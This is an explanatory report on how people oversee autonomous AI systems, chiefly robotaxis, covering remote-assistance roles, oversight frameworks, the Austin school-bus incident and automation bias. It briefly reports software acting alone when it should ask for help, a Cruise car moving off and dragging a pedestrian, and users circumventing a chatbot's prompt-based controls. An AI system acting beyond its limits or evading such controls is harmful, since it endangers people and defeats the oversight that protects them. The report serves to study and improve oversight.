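# Who oversees autonomous AI in the physical and social world: roles, skills and staffing

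## What does an organisation oversee when an AI acts on its own?

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions in the world without a person directing each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Others include delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents that answer customers and issue refunds. Human oversight is the work an organisation assigns to people to monitor such a system and step in when it may do harm. Some of these people deal with the system while it runs, and others study its record over months or check that it keeps to the law.

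The fullest public record of this work comes from robotaxis. The American company Waymo had about 3,000 robotaxis giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That month Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies fourteen questions about the people who help such vehicles remotely. All seven, including Aurora (2026), Waymo and Zoox, replied with some detail about when a person gets involved. These are the firms' own accounts, and every firm declined to disclose how often people intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office.

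### Autonomy and its bounds

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, defines autonomy narrowly in its January 2026 draft of *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The software takes over the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and planning manoeuvres in real time. This task does not include scheduling trips or choosing destinations. A passenger may summon a car and enter an address, but has no other part in its operation. A vehicle counts as autonomous if its software can do the whole driving task without anyone controlling or monitoring it, so a car that steers itself while its owner keeps watch does not qualify.

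An organisation that lets an AI drive still sets limits on its driving. The broadest is the operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed the system for, including the streets, speeds, weather and hours. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a firm that wants to carry the public must name this domain and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it, so instructing staff to keep them within it is not enough. The regulator may later restrict a firm's fleet size, locations, speeds or permitted weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, and local officials can close an area to driverless cars during an emergency.

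Some actions are off limits even within the domain. The law forbids a car to pass a school bus that has its stop sign out, for example. The firm sets other limits itself, and a person can sometimes lift them. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles from a base in Michigan, told the senator that its remote staff may approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour if the software proposes it.

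When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle falls back to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. It usually does this by pulling over. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, says that if a truck's request for help goes unanswered, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as leaving the freeway.

Stopping is not always enough to make a self-driving car safe. Many of the incidents in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) needed police or other first responders at the scene, either to reach remote help or to switch off the self-driving functions by hand. California's draft has a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for a driverless car that halts in a live traffic lane and stays there until someone drives it away, and firms that apply to carry the public must report such cases. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and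 Homewood, 2025) points out that a car that pulls over and waits for instructions is safe only if somebody notices that it has gone wrong. A passenger probably will, but if the firm switches the same car to parcel deliveries, there may be nobody to notice.

### One ride, from depot to drop-off

Waymo's letter to the senator and its *Fleet response* (2024) together show that a single ride involves a surprising number of people.

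Oversight of a driverless car service starts before anyone orders a car. Mechanics maintain the vehicle and service staff prepare it for passengers. Engineers test the current software release, including its ability to reject an unsafe suggestion from a remote human helper. Somebody also decides where and in what conditions the service runs. A mistake in this work can affect every car in the fleet, whereas a remote helper's mistake usually affects only one.

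Waymo says its remote staff do not continuously monitor its driverless cars, individually or in groups, and respond only when a car's software sends a request. If a car comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern, for example, the software may send a remote agent a question about which lane they close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the sensors have detected, and can rewind the feed to see what happened a moment earlier. Agents take seconds on average to answer. The software keeps driving in the meantime, and Waymo says in its letter that the software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent replies. The agent then returns to a general pool and may next help a different car.

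In harder situations, an agent can do more than answer the car's questions. The agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car faced a truck on a blocked, narrow street, and the agent guided the car into a private driveway, where Waymo's cars do not ordinarily go, to let the truck through. The car's software checks such proposals against what its sensors detect. In another example, the software held off on taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

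A remote assistant who spends a few seconds on a car's question can make the car less safe as well as safer. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Other people may get involved in a ride without a request from the software. California's rules give a company 30 seconds to answer a call from first responders, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. During a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got into a Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). After a collision, Waymo's Event Response Team, a group of senior agents in the United States,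 talks to the rider and the police, collects data for regulators and arranges towing. If the car stops and cannot restart, a roadside crew fetches it.

After the rider gets out, a remote agent may look into the cabin to check that it is empty and clean. Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car and audits the logs regularly, so it can still find a bad answer from this ride.

A customer-service agent's bounds are rules about what it may say, promise or spend. It might be allowed to explain the returns policy and refund a small purchase, but have to pass a large claim to an employee. The operator can write such rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives with each conversation, and the developer can train others into the model. Manheim and Homewood treat both as controls set in advance, and note that a user with direct access to the model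 can get round them by changing the prompt or retraining the model. A car can stop as a fallback, but an agent's false promise has already reached the customer by the time anyone reads it. A firm can often reverse a payment, though, as banks do with some frauds.

### Hazard, risk and the safety case

In safety engineering, a hazard is anything that could lead to harm, such as a cone layout that the software misreads or a remote assistant working from an outdated picture. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Misreading the cones poses a small risk at walking pace on an empty street and a much larger one beside a road crew at night. No operator can remove every hazard from a city, so most of the practical work goes into reducing risk.

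A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A case for dry daytime streets does not show that the system is safe on a motorway in snow. California requires firms to describe their safety case, with evidence ranging from engineering to cybersecurity, before they may carry the public. A safety management system is the organisation's standing arrangement for finding, reducing and checking risks once the service is running. The California DMV divides it into four parts: what the firm commits itself to, how it handles risks, how it checks that its measures work, and how it spreads safe practice among its staff. A sound safety case can become wrong within months if the software, the streets or the riders change, and the management system ought to catch this.

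Competence is a person's demonstrated ability to do a defined task to a required standard, including in abnormal conditions. It is specific to each task. For example, Waymo certifies its remote agents separately for each type of request, so an agent certified to check a cabin for litter needs a separate certification to propose a path around an obstacle.

### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed account of how such work fits together. Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields wrote it after a 2025 seminar in Germany. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation names people, trains them, and gives them the task of monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. It judges oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. By this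 definition, the police officer in Austin intervened but was not overseeing anything, because nobody had assigned or trained the officer to look after Waymo's cars.

They argue for at least three layers, and take their examples from a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI's report on one patient.
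- Systemic oversight deals with the pattern across many cases. A system designer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data, and eventually retrains the model.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to order the model's retraining.

People at each layer of oversight pass work to people at the others. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake in individual reports can tell the people able to change the model, since the corrections alone won't change it.

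Some cases do not fit the categories neatly. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance officers as monitoring in real time, which seems inconsistent with an officer who works from patients' reports. They also describe real-time oversight as continuous monitoring, but Waymo says that its remote assistants answer questions and do not monitor continuously. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says that its remote staff do monitor the fleet, although they give guidance only on request. Two firms with similar cars may therefore have quite different amounts of real-time oversight, even though "a human is available" would describe both.

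The evidence for the framework is also limited so far to case studies that use it as a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. On paper, the hiring case usefully exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. These case studies could not show whether organisations that adopt the layers have fewer accidents.

### Overseeing and controlling

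Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, though in everyday speech the two are much the same. They use "control" for measures that work before or during operation to prevent a failure, such as a speed limit in the software or a person with a hand on the brake. Oversight is review or governance, which finds failures, gets them corrected and gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. It can prevent harm only through some form of control, since an alarm is little use to a person who cannot act on it.

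Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly than Manheim and Homewood. Their radiologist, who overrides a report before it can harm the patient, is doing what Manheim and Homewood would more naturally call control. The broader sense is more useful for thinking about jobs, because the same employee often both watches and intervenes. In this sense, an overseer may have full control, partial control or hardly any.

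Remote work on vehicles ranges from watching to direct control. In remote monitoring, as *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes it, a person follows the car's behaviour live but cannot take over any of the driving. The industry's standard definition of remote assistance, which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes, limits it to "information or advice" for a vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. California's draft would also let a remote assistant prompt a car to go into its minimal risk condition, so the assistant could influence stopping but not steering. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates. Tesla told the senator that its remote operators can do this at up to 10 miles per hour.

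Waymo says that its software is in control of the vehicle at all times. Specially trained agents do have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. The school-bus case is a greater challenge to the claim, because the software did the driving but acted on the agent's wrong answer. The difference between advice and control depends partly on how often the software rejects the advice, and the companies have not published that figure.

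The same person may well both use an AI system and oversee it. Gaube and colleagues stress that their framework describes roles, and that one person can hold several. Their clearest example is air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft with the help of software that predicts collisions and recommends new routes. A controller also oversees the software each time they decide whether to accept or override a recommendation.

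Whether a person is part of a system's control or oversees it sometimes depends on where managers draw the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end. If the system includes the inspector, the inspector is part of its control, and any test of the system has to include the inspector's mistakes. If the system is only the line, the inspector oversees it from outside. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management but want it written down, because it affects how people run the system afterwards. A robotaxi firm has the same choice to make about its remote staff. If it counts them as part of the driving system, a wrong answer from them about a school bus is a failure of that system and belongs in its safety record.

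## Which jobs does a working autonomous system need?

A robotaxi firm needs to know what its remote staff do before it can decide whether they are part of the driving system. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks neither "driver" nor "assistant", the usual labels in public debate, fits them. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* instead names six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. Koopman expects a practical system to need most of them. People can fill each role remotely, over a data link, or on site, which means in the machine, beside it, or able to travel to it and use its physical controls. The paper uses robotaxis as its example, but Koopman offers the roles for nearly any AI that runs physical equipment.

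### Six roles and their duties

An operator performs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering a vehicle to keep it on the road, while software may manage the speed. The operator can steer from inside the car or from a desk in another city, and Koopman gives them a conventional driver's safety responsibilities in both cases.

A supervisor watches while software controls the system, and must notice danger without a prompt and step in soon enough. Someone in the driver's seat of a car that keeps its own lane is an on-site supervisor. A remote supervisor might have a copy of the car's controls, or only a shutdown button. Companies often put a supervisor in the car while they test self-driving software, but this has not always prevented deaths. In 2018, a test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined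 the oversight of the safety driver, according to its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

A decider answers a specific question or approves a specific plan when the system requests it. The question might be whether a traffic light is red or green, or whether it is safe to drive over an object. A person in the car can also be a decider, if the software requests permission before it changes lanes. Unlike a supervisor, who must notice problems personally, a decider relies on the software to detect them and request a decision.

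So a decider can do nothing about a danger that the software has missed. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the vehicle did not detect that it should ask for help. For instance, two companies' cars have driven into freshly poured concrete. Koopman also warns managers against treating few requests as a sign of success, because pressure to reduce them can lead the software to act alone when it should ask for help.

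In Koopman's account, a responder takes over when the request amounts to "what do I do now?" rather than a specific question. The vehicle may be stuck, in a collision, or carrying a passenger in trouble. The responder has to work out what is going on and may need to send a road crew or call the emergency services, so a responder can fail by being slow as well as by judging badly. The stakes can be higher than in any other role. After a crash, for example, somebody may be under the vehicle where its sensors cannot see. A Cruise robotaxi hit a woman and then, without waiting for remote help, moved off and dragged her underneath it.

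Standby staff must stay alert enough to take on one of the other roles within a set time. They may work in a remote call centre or a roadside crew, and Koopman includes gig workers who go out to close a door that a passenger has left open. Staff are accountable for being alert, but the company is responsible for setting shifts and workloads that make alertness possible. Koopman thinks the often quoted figure of 10 seconds may be enough for a person to take the wheel on an empty highway, but that taking over in a chaotic scene could require 45 seconds or a minute.

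A maintainer charges, cleans, checks, calibrates and repairs the equipment. The maintainer must follow the procedures and diagnose faults accurately so that a dangerous machine does not stay in service. Some of this work can be done remotely. For example, when a warning light comes on, a remote maintainer might decide whether the vehicle has to stop at once or can keep running until it is next at the depot.

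When one person holds several roles in a shift, their duties change with each role. A firm with many staff does not need everyone to be qualified for every role, as long as someone sends each problem to the right person. A person working alone on site may need to be able to fill every role.

A vehicle's official level of automation does not determine which of these roles it needs. Engineers commonly rate vehicles from 0 to 5 on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. The rating describes how the software and a driver divide the driving, but most of the six roles involve other work. At level 4, the software does all the driving within set conditions. Koopman points out that a level 4 service can still have deciders, responders and standby staff, and sometimes a human driver for trips outside its usual area.

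### Who does these jobs now

Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) identify four kinds of live work in an operations centre: remote assistance, rider and customer support, performance monitoring and incident response. They wrote their review, *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, with support from industry partners. They collected data at two centres and drew on staff who had worked in others. The table sets these four kinds of work beside Koopman's roles and the jobs that three companies described to Senator Markey.

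| Role | Waymo | Tesla | Aurora | Rudin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | No remote driving | Remote operators, as a last resort | No remote driving | Outside their definition of remote assistance |
| Supervisor | None remotely | None remotely | None remotely | Fleet monitoring comes closest |
| Decider | Remote assistance agents | Remote assistance operators | Remote assistance specialists | Remote assistance |
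| Responder | Event Response Team | The same operators, plus field staff | Not described | Incident response; rider support |
| Standby | Agents in a shared pool | Operators watching a queue of requests | Specialists on day and night shifts | Staff waiting in a queue |
| Maintainer | Mechanics and service staff | Not described | Not described | Local teams |

Tesla gives one group of people the widest range of roles. Its operators watch a queue of requests, and Tesla's software connects them to a car that needs help. They can advise the car, change its path, move it a short way forward or back, unlock its doors, restart its systems or, as a last resort, drive it. Tesla says that an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10. Tesla calls the whole job remote assistance, but in a few minutes the same employee could go from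 standby to decider to responder to operator, and end up with a driver's duties.

Waymo divides the work among more people. Ordinary agents in the United States and the Philippines handle simpler requests, and the Event Response Team handles collisions and other complex events. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. The agent only prompts the car, which then creeps forward a short distance at fixed steering angles. No person keeps a control loop going, so Waymo is right that this is not remote driving by Koopman's definition.

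Deciders are harder to tell from responders, because they may use the same tool. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries, and the car stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. A remote agent might use the same tool to suggest a path past a badly parked van, but deciding when it is safe to move a car that has just hit a child takes a responder's judgement, as the Cruise case shows.

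Aurora's specialists are deciders and cannot drive the trucks. Aurora compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects Senator Markey's comparison of its agents to aircraft dispatchers, saying that aircraft dispatchers actively monitor flights and its agents do not monitor cars. Both companies' letters say that remote staff wait for the vehicle to request help.

Waiting for help is riskier for a heavy truck at speed. Developers told Rudin and colleagues that remote assistance takes place while the vehicle is fully stopped, but a truck that stops on a highway before it asks for help may cause a crash. They suggest that the truck should slow down gradually while the assistant assesses the scene, and pull over if the assistant doesn't answer in time.

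Deciders' work also changes as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi company, says that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting round unusual stationary obstacles. The figure is now about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. The cases that still reach a person are probably less routine now.

None of the seven companies describes remote staff whose duty is to spot danger unprompted. Zoox's staff come closest because they monitor the fleet, but without a duty to intervene, this is not supervision in Koopman's sense. Nuro, which makes self-driving software, writes of remote assistants "who supervise vehicles", but elsewhere in its letter it describes them as giving limited input to resolve unusual situations, which sounds like the job of a decider.

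Rudin and colleagues found that operations centres do need somebody to notice problems. They distinguish three kinds of remote assistance. In an approval, the vehicle proposes options and the assistant picks one. In an input, the assistant supplies the answer, for example by drawing a route. In a request, the assistant starts the exchange, by telling the vehicle to stop or by closing an area to the fleet. They add that a separate team may have to watch for situations that call for a request. For example, if a large crowd is about to overload the mobile phone network, a person can keep the cars away before any of them loses its connection. Koopman's account of a supervisor watching one machine does not quite cover this kind of fleet supervision.

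How a firm allocates staff limits which roles they can fill. Rudin and colleagues describe centres that assign an assistant to a fixed set of vehicles, and others where the next free person in a queue takes the next request. An assistant with a fixed set is supposed to keep track of those vehicles constantly, and so could act as a supervisor, whereas an assistant from the queue has usually never seen the vehicle before.

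Passengers also need support from people. Koopman counts open-ended help for passengers as a responder's work, while Rudin and colleagues give it to a separate team with a voice link to the cabin. Motional's remote agents can neither see nor hear inside its cars, so they would need somebody else's help to look after a sick passenger. A remote centre cannot replace people on the ground either. California will penalise robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A firm that cannot free a car remotely will need somebody near enough to reach it within that time.

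### The wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the clearest public example of a decider's mistake, which happened in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way on the undivided road, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right, and then an agent in Novi answered "No". The Waymo passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind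 it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them had no connection to Waymo's software or agents. There was no crash.

One of Koopman's examples of a remote decider's work is judging whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus that the car should stop for, which is almost exactly what this agent had to do. The agent had no duty to watch the car before the prompt arrived, and then only had to look at the scene and answer correctly.

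Waymo's car had correctly stopped when it sent the prompt, and the answer led it to drive on. The wrong "No" sent it past children who were boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have made an empty car wait briefly. A designer could allow for this difference by requiring a second opinion before an answer releases a stopped car. The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the mistake. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a single "No" does not show which of them the agent got wrong.

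The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was working from a delayed picture. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, and according to the office's own report, the Waymo staff without US licences are in the Philippines. Waymo puts the typical delay to its American centres at about 150 milliseconds each way. The bus was standing still with its stop arms out, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have looked much the same. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see on the screen or how long the agent took to answer, and either might matter more.

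The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency lists the case as ongoing. Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until early 2028. When the investigation opened, Waymo's chief safety officer said the company's record around school buses was better than human drivers', according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

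The January case is unlike the earlier ones in Austin. Waymo blamed those on software that made its vehicles move off too soon to avoid holding up the bus, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA is now examining whether Waymo's fix worked.

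### Assistant or driver?

All seven companies told Senator Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. Nuro calls its software the only driver and operator of the vehicle in driverless mode. May Mobility says that its software must approve every suggestion from a remote agent and can reject, adjust or delay it. The companies also rely on the industry's own best practice for remote assistance, which was developed under Aurora's lead and published by a consortium of self-driving companies in 2023. It states that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as the driving task. In 2025, Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audit its remote assistance. The auditors confirmed that Waymo followed the best practice, and they checked whether its agents' work counted as assistance or as remote driving. Such an audit cannot show whether the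 industry's definition of remote assistance is a good one.

Koopman disputes the definition. He argues that a vehicle needs a person's answer only when its software is not sure enough to act, so the answer must affect what the vehicle does, and the person who gives it must take due care over it. This duty covers only the decision that the person made, but Koopman considers it a real safety duty. He adds that identifying an object or reading a traffic light is part of the driving task, even if it is a small part. The California definition supports this view, because it counts watching the road as part of driving. Other work, such as dealing with a crash, falls outside the driving task but can still get somebody hurt.

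Waymo replies that its software sometimes requests more context even when it could confidently proceed, and that it usually resolves the situation before the agent answers. The agent has no influence in those cases, so it would be odd to hold them responsible. But this reply does not cover answers that arrive in time and change the car's behaviour, as in Austin. Koopman thinks it does not matter in such cases whether the software needed the answer or requested it as a precaution. The companies have not disclosed how often an answer changes what a car does.

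The firms say their software can reject bad advice, but it can do so more reliably for some advice than for others. If an agent draws a path around an obstacle, the software can check the path against its sensor data. If an agent answers a question of fact, the software has much less to check the answer against, because it asks when it can't reliably determine the answer itself. Zoox says its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", but the robotaxi can only compare guidance with its own model of its surroundings, which may be wrong or incomplete in exactly the cases where it asks.

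Koopman sometimes calls too many people drivers. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* describes a case in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and caused a mishap involving a crossing vehicle that had right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. The paper concludes that anyone whose input leads directly to a mishap is "in some sense" a driver, which would seem to include someone who marks a closed road as open on the car's map. With the six roles, Koopman can say that the assistant had a duty to read the light correctly without saying that the assistant was driving.

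Koopman's claim that the industry gives remote assistants no responsibility for safety is not quite fair. In their letters, the firms mostly make a different claim, that the vehicle keeps control, and Tesla says its operators "are responsible for ensuring safe trip progression" when the software requests help. The firms also treat a wrong answer from an assistant as serious. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, and Aurora's safety department analyses any crash during a remote session.

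Rudin and colleagues take a middle position. They agree with the companies that a remote assistant is never responsible for carrying out the driving task. But they say a firm must develop, test and run remote assistance as a safety-critical function until it has enough evidence that the assistance does not introduce safety risks. They admit that the line between safety-critical work and other work in these centres is not well defined. Where a function does affect safety, they want it included in the firm's safety case. This is probably the most useful rule for a company, because it does not depend on whether the word "driver" fits. It would also require the firm to test how often its agents are wrong and how often the software catches their errors. The Austin case suggests that how often the software catches errors matters a great deal.

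Koopman assigns the duty to a different party than Rudin and colleagues do, but the two views are compatible. An agent can owe a duty of care in giving a single answer, while the company owes one in designing the screen, wording the question and setting the time allowed. Koopman says it is unjust to scapegoat someone whose job design made mistakes inevitable. He also thinks an injured person should not have to work out whether the agent or the software was at fault before getting redress. He leaves the details of legal liability for another time.

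### The same roles at sea

Cargo ships are a good test of Koopman's claim that the roles apply well beyond robotaxis, because shipping has long had rules about who does what on board. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is introducing a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, with a binding version to follow. The code allows for a remote operations centre, from which people run some or all of a ship's functions.

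Several roles carry over easily to crewless ships. Someone on shore who steers the ship through a harbour is a remote operator, and someone who approves the software's plan to turn away from another ship is a decider. Koopman gives the example of a remote maintainer who switches on an installed spare part in the middle of a mission. This matters little for a taxi a few miles from its depot, but a crewless ship may be days from the nearest engineer.

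A ship cannot do without a supervisor as easily as a robotaxi can. Waymo says that nobody continuously watches its cars, but the international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight and hearing at all times. To work as Waymo does, a shipping company would have to persuade regulators that cameras, microphones and software amount to a proper look-out. Otherwise it would need someone watching the screens for the whole voyage.

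Emergency response is harder still on a ship with nobody aboard. On a crewed ship, the people who fight a fire are already there. Help for an uncrewed ship may be many hours away, and in mid-ocean the ship has nowhere nearby to stop safely. A ship's master must also go to the aid of people in distress at sea where possible, including people from other vessels. A remote crew could relay the call and bring the ship closer, but it might have no way to lift anybody out of the water.

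A ship's master has no equivalent among the six roles. Delegates working on the IMO code agreed in 2023 that a ship must have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master may be on shore but must have the means to intervene. Other people may steer, keep watch and repair the engine, but the master answers for the ship as a whole. Koopman's duties belong to particular tasks, so they do not show who is responsible if everyone does their own task properly and the ship still runs aground. The robotaxi companies do not describe anyone like a master either. The agent in Michigan can answer for the "No", but Waymo's account of its staff does not mention anyone who answers for that car's whole trip through Austin.

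## What must overseers be able to do, and how is that tested?

Waymo certifies its agents for each type of request, so the agent who wrongly answered "No" about the Austin school bus had presumably passed a test on similar questions. A pass shows that someone can do the task when they know they are being tested, but it is weaker evidence of how they will do on an ordinary shift, when nearly every request is routine.

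### What the work demands

An overseer often joins a situation halfway through. A driver ten minutes into a trip knows that the road is slippery and that the van ahead keeps braking, while a remote agent receives some camera views and a question. The remote agent lacks what researchers call situation awareness, a grasp of what is nearby, what it means and what will probably happen next. Gaube and colleagues consider it necessary for a safe handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence.

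When the AI carries on working, the person has to notice that its output is wrong. Gaube and colleagues say this depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, whether this particular overseer can recognise them, and whether the available interventions work. They also set a more demanding standard, synergy, in which overseers correct the wrong outputs and trust the right ones, so that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Refusing therefore takes judgement as well as caution, because a remote agent who rejects every doubtful plan will leave cars standing in live traffic lanes.

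How much time an overseer has to respond depends on the role. A decider helping a stopped car may have time to look twice, but a supervisor in the driver's seat may have only a couple of seconds.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. First, the overseer needs enough causal power to change what the system does or limit its effects. A person with a brake pedal has more of this power than a remote agent whose advice the software may not follow. Second, the overseer needs epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the system and the situation to judge whether to act. Third, they need self-control, the ability to carry out their own decisions, which exhaustion or alcohol can take away. Fourth, they need fitting intentions, which someone who approves everything to meet a speed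 target lacks, however skilled they are.

Training can supply only part of what overseers need, because the employer chooses the tools, the information on the screen, the shifts and the targets. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related requirement called tracing, which means that a system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it, not just to a manager who is responsible on paper.

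### Catching errors in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to. A decider who approves a car's proposed route is mainly at risk of errors of commission, while a supervisor watching for danger is mainly at risk of errors of omission. The Austin mistake fits neither kind well, because the car sent a question without a recommendation.

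*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the experimenters had prepared. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

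Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered radiography students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. The feedback helped both groups overall, even though the model performed poorly. The effect may have been larger in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment because they first gave their readers a reason to trust the AI.

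Test results also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine had paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts the kind of task they do at work found much weaker evidence, or none. This is encouraging for companies that employ trained specialists, but expertise is not a reliable defence, because Dratsch's radiologists showed automation bias even though they were experts reading mammograms.

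Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Remote assistance can have the same imbalance in effort. Motional's agents can approve the plan a car proposes or suggest another path, and if approving takes one click while drawing a path takes half a minute, agents have an incentive to approve.

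Most of these experiments probably overstate how well people catch rare errors. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the later cases in Dratsch's experiment, and a system with that error rate would not stay in service for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An overseer whose system is wrong once in a thousand times has a harder task than the people in either experiment.

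Errors of omission are harder to study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public, and classed fewer than a tenth of the answers in either group as automation bias. But everyone saw the AI's advice before they could correct anything, so the experiment could not show whether they would have noticed a problem the AI had missed, and it is weak evidence about supervisors.

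Warning people that a system makes mistakes does not seem to be enough. In the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. Showing them the AI's arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

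### Staying alert

Supervising a system is duller than making the decisions oneself, and this dullness is a hazard. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how long people could watch for rare signals, as radar operators had to. Volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour.

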